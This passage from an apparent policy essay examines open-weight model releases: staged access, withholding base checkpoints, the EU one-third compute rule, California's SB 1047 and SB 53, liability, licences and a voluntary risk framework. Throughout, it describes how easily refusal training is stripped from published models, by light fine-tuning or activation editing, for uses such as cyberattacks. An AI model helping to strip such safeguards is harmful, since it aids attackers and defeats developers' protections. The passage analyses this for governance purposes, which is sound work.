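The comparison with hacking is imperfect because image models run on home computers, misusing them takes little skill, and defenders have no equivalent of a software patch. Still, when all five premises held and misuse was easy, as with image models, thousands of people made derivatives, and better later versions did not replace the ones they wanted.

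### The choices a developer keeps

Before release, a developer still decides what to publish, when, and who gets it first.

A developer can publish a smaller or weaker version and keep the strongest one hosted. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, looking for misuse after each release. Z.ai did something similar, perhaps unintentionally, when it published the 320-billion-weight GLM-5.3 Flash while holding back the full GLM-5.3. Releasing models in stages by size works only if each step is small enough for problems to show up before the next one, and slow or hidden misuse may not show up at all.

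A period of hosted access before the weights come out lets the developer watch real use and fix the problems it finds while it can still cancel the release. The delay is more credible if the developer says beforehand what result would lead it to cancel. Otherwise, after two weeks of publicity and with partners waiting, it will be under pressure to release the weights whatever the tests find.

A two-week delay gives the developer time to add filters and more refusal training, but not to retrain a large model on filtered data. Filters and refusal training are the protections that people can most easily remove from a published model. A developer that wants to protect an open release by leaving a gap in the model's knowledge has to plan that gap before pretraining.

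The delay is more useful if developers give early access to defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, security companies and government testers. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Its arrangement resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted programme for Mythos Preview, but the main difference was that Z.ai set a date after which everyone would have the model. Defenders had about two weeks with GLM-5.3, much less than the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured between hosted and open models. Organisations often need more than two weeks just to install an existing fix.

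### Withholding the base checkpoint

A developer can also publish the assistant and keep its base model private, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 32B. People then can't avoid the assistant's refusal training by starting from the base model.

Withholding the base model and releasing only the assistant currently reduces the risk very little, because the assistant's refusals are so easy to remove. The assistant is also an easier starting point than the base model, because nobody has to teach it to follow instructions and use tools.

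GLM-5.3's hacking skills improved entirely through post-training, so the post-trained checkpoint is more useful than the base model to an attacker who wants them. A developer worried mainly about cyberattacks would do better to release the base model and keep the post-trained one private, although a well-funded group could try to reproduce the post-training.

Dangerous knowledge is different, because the assistant inherits most of it from the base model. Even if the developer withholds the base model, anyone who removes the assistant's refusals can access that knowledge.

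Withholding the base model would matter if the developer later added a protection that lasted. Suppose a developer erased some knowledge during post-training so thoroughly that restoring it took a year of work. Publishing the base model would give everyone a copy with the knowledge intact, and so would publishing any other checkpoint that still contained it. No outside test has confirmed a protection of that kind, but a developer who expects to have one should think carefully before publishing checkpoints, because it can't recall them.

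| What someone wants | If both checkpoints are public | If only the assistant is public |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant without refusals | train the base model, or remove the assistant's refusals | remove the assistant's refusals |
| Skills that came from post-training | start from the assistant | start from the assistant |
| Knowledge that post-training really erased | start from the base model | find the text and teach it again |
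| Evidence of what post-training changed | compare the two | estimate it from the assistant alone |

Researchers are affected most when a developer withholds a base model. They need matching base and assistant checkpoints to find out whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, how deeply refusal training changes a model, and whether a behaviour came from pretraining. Grafting also needs a base model to train on. Developers who want to build their own assistant lose a good starting point. Ai2 made Tülu 3 405B from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, and would otherwise have had to start from an assistant whose behaviour Meta had already shaped.

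Developers could offer the base model to approved researchers under an agreement not to share it. This would preserve some research, but it would exclude people without the right connections, and a single leak would make the checkpoint public. Restricting access this way makes sense for a model with a protection worth preserving. For most open-weight models in 2026, anyone can remove the refusals for a small sum, so withholding the base checkpoint hinders researchers more than attackers.

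## Who is responsible for a derivative under licences and law

Suppose someone modifies a published model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests and uploads the result, and another person uses it in a cyberattack. The attacker has committed a crime, but it is much less clear whether the person who modified the model has made a new one, and so taken on legal duties, and what responsibility the original developer still has. Regulators mostly answer the first question by measuring how much computation the modification used. The second is a question of liability, and it was central to the dispute over a Californian bill in 2024. Developers also try to settle both questions in advance through their licences.

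### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has capabilities that pose "systemic risk". Its provider must also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

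The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. The Commission's principle is that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical indicator is the number of operations C used in training:

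C_modification > C_original / 3

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model that poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold usually has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier has all the duties of a provider of such a model and must notify the Commission.

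The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model, from the start of the main pretraining run, as part of that model's lifecycle. On this reading, the Think model that Ai2 made from Olmo 3 Base is a later stage of the same model.

The original developer remains the provider of its own model and must keep its documentation up to date. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also keep assessing that risk. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This seems to imply that the provider should foresee what smaller modifications can do, including removing refusals, although the guidelines don't state this explicitly.

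The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

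A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the rule for modifiers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives the one-third figure, and describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider.

### The rule applied to Trinity Large

For some dense language models, which use all their weights for every token, the guidelines approximate training compute as 6 × weights × tokens. Arcee's Trinity Large uses only about 13 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token, so the sensible figure to enter is the active weights:

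6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A company that fine-tunes the model on 20 billion tokens of instructions uses

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ operations

The fine-tuning would use about 0.12% of the original compute. To become a provider under the one-third rule, the company would have to train on about 5.7 trillion tokens. On Nvidia H100 processors running at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, the fine-tuning would take under 900 processor-hours, while reaching the threshold would take about 250,000.

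Counting all 400 billion weights would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations and put Trinity well over the systemic-risk threshold. This wouldn't affect the company's share, because the same error would inflate both figures, but it would greatly increase Arcee's duties.

When developers check whether a model poses systemic risk, they must also count the computing used to generate any private synthetic data, including data they discarded. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active weight, and Trinity's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens. The models that generated them would have needed about 500 billion active weights to bring Trinity's total to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, unless the supplier discarded much of their output. Trinity is therefore probably below the threshold.

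The rule has a gap where an outsider's training pushes a model over the 10²⁵ threshold. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and an outsider adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total passes 10²⁵, but the modification is only 22% of the original compute, so the outsider doesn't become a provider under the one-third indicator. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, describes an earlier AI Office proposal that would have covered this case. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines has no such provision.

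### Whether compute tracks risk

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training an adapter on 1,600 harmless examples often weakened a chat model's refusals. If each example had 500 tokens, the adapter was trained on 800,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they used, was trained on about 15 trillion. An outsider would need to train it on roughly six million times as much text as was used for the adapter to reach the EU threshold. Removing refusals by editing a model's internal activity may need no training.

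The rule can also apply to changes that add little danger. For example, a company that trained Trinity on 6 trillion tokens of recipes and restaurant reviews would become a provider.

The European Commission also chose compute because modifiers can calculate it easily and because a large training run usually involves a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and documentation. A relative threshold treats small and large models alike, since training on a given amount of text takes more operations in a larger model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". The rule is therefore a reasonably good way to decide who should write documentation, but a poor way to find dangerous derivatives.

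Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a short structured check for major new risks. A modifier who found such a risk would become a provider, however little compute they had used. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the check, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The check tracks risk more closely than compute alone, but it gives modifiers less certainty, and people who remove refusals on purpose are the least likely to do it.

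Regulators could instead measure how differently the modified model behaves. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, propose comparing the two models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. Simpler measures, such as compute or the amount of data, could then replace these tests if experiments showed that they predicted the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that no objective cut-off separates an altered model from a new one, so the threshold has to be a policy choice. A behavioural test would also need to include harmful requests, because a derivative that no longer refuses them might still match its parent on every question about history or mathematics.

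Some European rules depend instead on how a system is used. In Hacker and Holweg's reading, an employer who screens job applicants with a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even without changing the model's weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that repurposing a system can move it into a higher risk tier. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers systems sold for that purpose and systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such images, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

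The ban suits image-model derivatives much better than a compute threshold does, because an adapter that takes 15 minutes to train can do serious harm. But the ban applies to AI systems, and the maker of an adapter may argue that a file of weights is only a component of a system.

### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Its "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If fine-tuning used more operations than that and cost over $10 million, the result would have counted as a new covered model and the fine-tuner as its developer.

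The bill's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations was 30% of the original training for the smallest model it covered, which was close to the EU's threshold, but the consequences below it were very different. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model whose refusals had been removed with very little computing was still a derivative, so the original developer had to plan for it before release.

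The bill made some allowance for open weights. Its shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, and it required developers to take reasonable care, so they would not automatically have been liable for a harmful derivative. Newsom objected mainly to the size threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting.

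SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no category for derivatives. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report when deploying it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The operations counted for a model include any later training its developer applies to an earlier model, but someone counts as a frontier developer only if they used that much computing themselves. A person who removes the refusals from a frontier model therefore has no duties under SB 53.

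| Rule | Small modification | Very large modification |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | the modifier has no provider duties; the original provider keeps its own | the modifier becomes a provider |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | the original developer must take reasonable care over the derivative | the modifier becomes the developer of a new covered model |
| SB 53 | the modifier has no duties; the original developer must disclose how it manages risk | the modifier has duties if their own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations |

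None of these Californian rules would apply to Trinity Large, whose training took about 1.3% of the compute they require.

### Should the original developer be liable?

Disclosure laws leave who pays for harm to ordinary liability law, which courts have hardly tested on modified models. The main argument for making the developer pay is that the developer can often prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg apply this reasoning to regulation generally, arguing that one company acting at the source is more efficient than a thousand acting downstream. The developer also knows that people will remove the model's refusals. The modifier may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so if the developer isn't liable, the victim may get nothing.

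One argument against holding the original developer liable is that it cannot control what others do with its model. During the debate over SB 1047, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that liability for other people's misuse would discourage open release. A large company could buy insurance or keep its weights private more easily than a university could. With fewer open releases, researchers and defenders would lose the benefits of open weights. Strict liability for the developer could also make people who modify models less careful.

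A duty of reasonable care is a compromise between these positions. A common way to express it is that a developer should take a precaution if its cost B is less than the harm L it would prevent multiplied by the reduction Δp in the probability of that harm:

B < Δp · L

Suppose filtering the pretraining data would cost $500,000 and lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Filtering would reduce the expected loss by $1 million, twice its cost, so the developer should filter. In practice, nobody can estimate the probabilities this precisely. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, which would make it hard for a developer to argue that it was too expensive. The developer could still argue that filtering might not work on a larger model.

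Reasonable care would also not require a developer to stop a well-funded group from spending millions of dollars to teach its model a new skill. But anyone who publishes a model in 2026 can foresee that others will remove its refusals, so it is fair to expect a developer to test a version without them before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

To help work out who caused a particular harm, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original model so that investigators can test both versions with the same prompts. If only the modified version produces the harmful output, the modifier is probably at fault. This test works well when fine-tuning introduces a bias or a false accusation. It can mislead when someone has removed refusals, because the original will refuse and appear safe even if all the dangerous knowledge came from it. A fairer comparison would include a version of the original with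 only its refusals removed.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Hacker and Holweg argue that someone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the directive and may be liable for defects. They want the same test to determine who is a provider and who is a manufacturer. Currently, the Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law, so a modifier could stay far below their one-third threshold and still have to compensate an injured person. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover a hobbyist who uploads a harmful derivative.

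### What licences can do

Developers try to control derivatives through licences, which can forbid certain uses, require credit, and oblige anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the same terms. A licence can't determine what the developer owes to an injured third party, who never agreed to it.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Terms for large companies | What derivatives must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
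| MIT | none | none | copyright and licence notice |
| Apache 2.0 | none | none | the licence, existing notices and a note of changed files |
| Modified MIT (Moonshot's Kimi K2) | none | must display "Kimi K2" in products above a certain size | copyright and licence notice |
| Llama 3.1 Community License (Meta) | a list in Meta's use policy | must ask Meta for a licence above a certain size | the agreement, "Built with Llama", and a name starting with "Llama" |

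MIT and Apache 2.0 are **permissive licences**. They let people modify a model, sell the result and release their own changes under different terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and Ai2 released Olmo 3 under the same licence.

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, added one condition to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 in 2025. A commercial product built on the model or a derivative must prominently display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The condition protects Moonshot's reputation and marketing but does not restrict harmful use.

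Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 are much tighter. Companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Meta's use policy forbids uses including weapons development, malware and fraud. The licence also requires the name of a derivative to start with "Llama". This rule covers distillation as well as fine-tuning, because it applies even to models trained on Llama's outputs. Ai2 followed it by publishing Tülu 3 405B on Hugging Face under a name that starts with "Llama-3.1". Llama 3.3 has the same rule, but DeepSeek named one of its derivatives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with "Llama" near the end.

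A licence can also affect the developer's legal duties. The European Commission exempts providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from most documentation duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Meta's licence doesn't qualify because it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Moonshot's is harder to classify because the Commission's guidelines allow licences to require credit but disqualify those with restrictions triggered by user numbers. Developers can keep the exemption while restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, such as weapons development, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

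#### Limits of enforcement

To enforce a use restriction, a developer first has to notice a breach in copies of the model it can't monitor. It then has to identify the person responsible and sue them, perhaps in another country. The developer's own losses may be small even if the harm to others is large, leaving it little financial reason to enforce the restriction.

It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights, because training software sets them automatically. If it doesn't, a licence may be only a contract between the developer and the people who accepted it. Someone who receives a copy from a friend may never have agreed to the original terms. The same is true of someone who downloads a derivative whose uploader changed the licence, as uploaders on Hugging Face often do.

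Use restrictions in a licence do little to stop people who mean harm. The licence for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, banned using the model to exploit or harm minors and required anyone who shared a derivative to include the same ban, but offenders who were already breaking criminal law had no reason to obey it.

Licences have more influence over established companies, which have lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect. A model hub or hosting company can also cite a licence breach as a reason to remove a derivative. These effects are useful, but they apply mostly to people who were unlikely to cause a disaster.

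### US federal policy on open weights

US export rules offer only limited control over open weights. They generally exclude software and technology published for anyone to obtain. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged American companies to release open models.

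The government intervened more in 2026. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In October, a Lawfare analysis described the combined effect as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats open-weight models differently.

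Giving testers access before release would be more valuable for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because no later order could take every copy offline. For that access to be useful, testers would need the weights themselves and enough time to fine-tune them as an attacker would.

A voluntary American framework also does little about foreign models, and most new derivatives now descend from Chinese ones. US policy affects Chinese models mainly through controls on hardware. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule could slow development of the next Chinese open model, but it can't affect derivatives of models already published.

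### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai's joint framework, published in November 2026, is voluntary too, but it deals directly with derivatives. Tse and colleagues ask developers to assess a range of possible modified versions as well as the model they release. Developers consider what the model could do if a well-resourced actor fine-tuned it, who might use it and in what settings, and weigh this against society's capacity to withstand the harm.

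The result places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by offering hosted access or admitting only vetted researchers while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release. If it discovers the danger only after publishing, the response has to come from hubs, hosting companies and defenders.

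The framework also recommends new tests whenever a model's training data, post-training, tools or form of release changes materially. This would be a more sensible trigger for outsiders than a third of the original compute, since a small amount of new data can matter a great deal. Tse and colleagues want companies that adapt, host or deploy a model to have their own safety procedures. They leave open who should be responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

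The developer decides which zone its model belongs in, and the framework has no penalty for deciding wrongly. The framework takes its definitions of unacceptable risk from a companion document and combines the factors through "holistic judgment", so two companies could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

Tse and colleagues present the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access. The framework's test for a full release is whether the risk would be acceptable with the safeguards removed, but the framework does not include this assessment for GLM-5.3.
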